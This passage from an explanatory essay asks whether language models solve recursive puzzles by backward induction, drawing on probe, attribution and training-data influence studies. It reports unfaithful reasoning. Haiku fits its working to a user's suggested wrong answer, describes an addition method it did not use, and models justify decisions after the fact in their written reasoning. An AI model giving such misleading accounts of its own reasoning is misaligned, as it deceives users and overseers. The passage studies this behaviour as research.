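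Later studies differ on how common this is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead. Planning a rhyme resembles backward induction in that a later word shapes earlier ones, but the model only has to pick a word that fits. A solver doing backward induction has to calculate the result of each stage from the rules.

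A third example looks more like backward induction. Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Haiku divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, though in radians it is about 0.76. Suppressing the components for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku changed its working to match.

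Haiku took the answer from the user and chose a number to support it, which is justification after the fact. Backward induction derives the answer from the rules. If Haiku solved the pirate puzzle its own way, it would assume that P5 keeps 98 coins and invent a P4 division to make that true. Its answer would then depend on the user's suggestion and not on the voting threshold, the reverse of what happens in backward induction.

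Haiku could also describe a method it hadn't used. To add 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate of the total with a memorised rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, Haiku described adding the ones and carrying the 1. A model could similarly describe backward induction after solving a puzzle another way.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. It also doesn't explain what determines which earlier tokens the model uses. Failing to find backward induction with this method would therefore be weak evidence that a model doesn't use it.

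### Answers that probes can read before the reasoning

Studies from 2026 have looked for decisions that reasoning models make before writing out their reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe of a model's internal activity to predict whether it would call a tool, such as a search engine, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often went on to justify the new decision in its written reasoning.

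*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easier questions, probes could often detect the final answer near the start of the reasoning, well before the text indicated it. On harder questions, the probes' predictions and the text approached the answer at a similar pace, so the model seems to have needed the written steps.

In the five-pirate puzzle, a probe might therefore find the answer, 98, before the model's reasoning reaches the two-pirate case. The model could have recalled the answer or computed it internally, as it could when it answers correctly with reasoning switched off. Testing variants of the puzzle can help show which it did.

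*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a simple probe for yes-or-no questions. It takes the model's average activity just before the reasoning starts, once for prompts the model goes on to answer "yes" and once for those it answers "no", and uses the difference to classify new prompts. A tester could apply the probe to puzzles that ask whether the first proposer survives, with varying numbers of pirates and coins and a different number of votes needed at each stage.

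With five pirates and one coin, P5 dies under the original threshold but survives if a proposal needs more than half of the votes. If the probe indicated "dies" for the second version, but the model worked through the stages and answered "survives", the model would have overturned an early answer through its written reasoning. If the probe instead detected the right answer early across many irregular versions, internal computation would be more likely than recall.

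### Documents that show a method

Another approach is to ask which training documents a model drew on. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They took five million documents from the models' training data and estimated how giving each one slightly more weight in training would change the probability of a particular response. They did this for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions involved simple arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and linear equations.

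For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in these documents | Reasoning questions with the answer in these documents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The answers to some reasoning steps did appear elsewhere in the five million documents, but not in the most influential ones. For the slope questions, the most influential documents often showed how to calculate a slope, as a formula or in code. Such documents ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, even though the numbers were different.

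These results are evidence against answer recall on simple mathematics. However, Ruis and colleagues sampled only a small part of the training data, so they could have missed rare documents that had more influence. They consider this unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so relevant. They also did not examine the later stage of training, in which the models learned to follow instructions.

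The results fit rule recall well, since the slope formula works for any two points, just as "leave a multiple of four" works for any pile. But a document can also teach a general method, such as labelling every pile from zero upward. A model that learned this method and applied it to a game with new rules would be deriving its answer. Ferguson's notes on the stone game contain both the multiple-of-four rule and the labelling method, so evidence that the notes influenced an answer wouldn't show which one the model had used.

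A developer with access to the training data could learn more by comparing which pages influenced the model's answers to regular and irregular games. If pages with the formula mainly influenced its answers to regular games, while explanations of the general method influenced its answers to irregular ones, the model would probably be using a different method for each. A famous puzzle may be more like a factual question. If a model recalls that P5 keeps 98 coins, pages that state this answer should rank high in influence.

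### Looking for backward induction in a language model

No published study seems to have shown what happens inside a language model as it solves a recursive game by backward induction. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* examined models' internal beliefs about hidden information, which is a different problem. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied a mechanism that suppresses the equilibrium move in the prisoner's dilemma, not one that works backward through the rounds. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) looked for representations of threats, symmetry and the winner in a board game, all of which a model could read from the current position.

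The small networks show that a transformer can learn to work backward, but they are weak evidence about what large language models do. Brinkmann's network was trained only on trees and Leela's only on chess, and neither could learn from written solutions. A language model's training data includes the solutions to famous puzzles, so it has more opportunity to recall them. Language models also have far more varied training and many more layers, so the depth limit of a six-layer network doesn't directly apply to them.

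The irregular game with four stop-or-pass decisions would make a good test for an open model. The correct choices are to stop at the first three decisions and pass at the fourth. With written reasoning switched off, the tester could use many games with random payoffs to train a probe for the choice at each decision. The tester could then alter one of these choices inside the model and see whether the earlier ones change as follows:

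| Choice altered inside the model | Expected choice at decision 2 | Expected choice at decision 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | stop | stop |
| Decision 2, from stop to pass | pass (altered) | pass |
| Decision 3, from stop to pass | pass | pass |
| Decision 4, from pass to stop | stop | stop |

The last row is a control. Stopping at the fourth decision would give A only 1 point, so A would still stop at the third and take 6, and the earlier choices would not change. If a model's choices followed this pattern across many games, that would be strong evidence of backward induction without written steps.

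A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might store each player's expected payoffs instead of their choices. The tester should look for those payoffs too before concluding that the model doesn't work backward. Outside researchers can run this experiment only on models whose internal activity they can read and change, so the developers would have to run it on most of the strongest commercial models.
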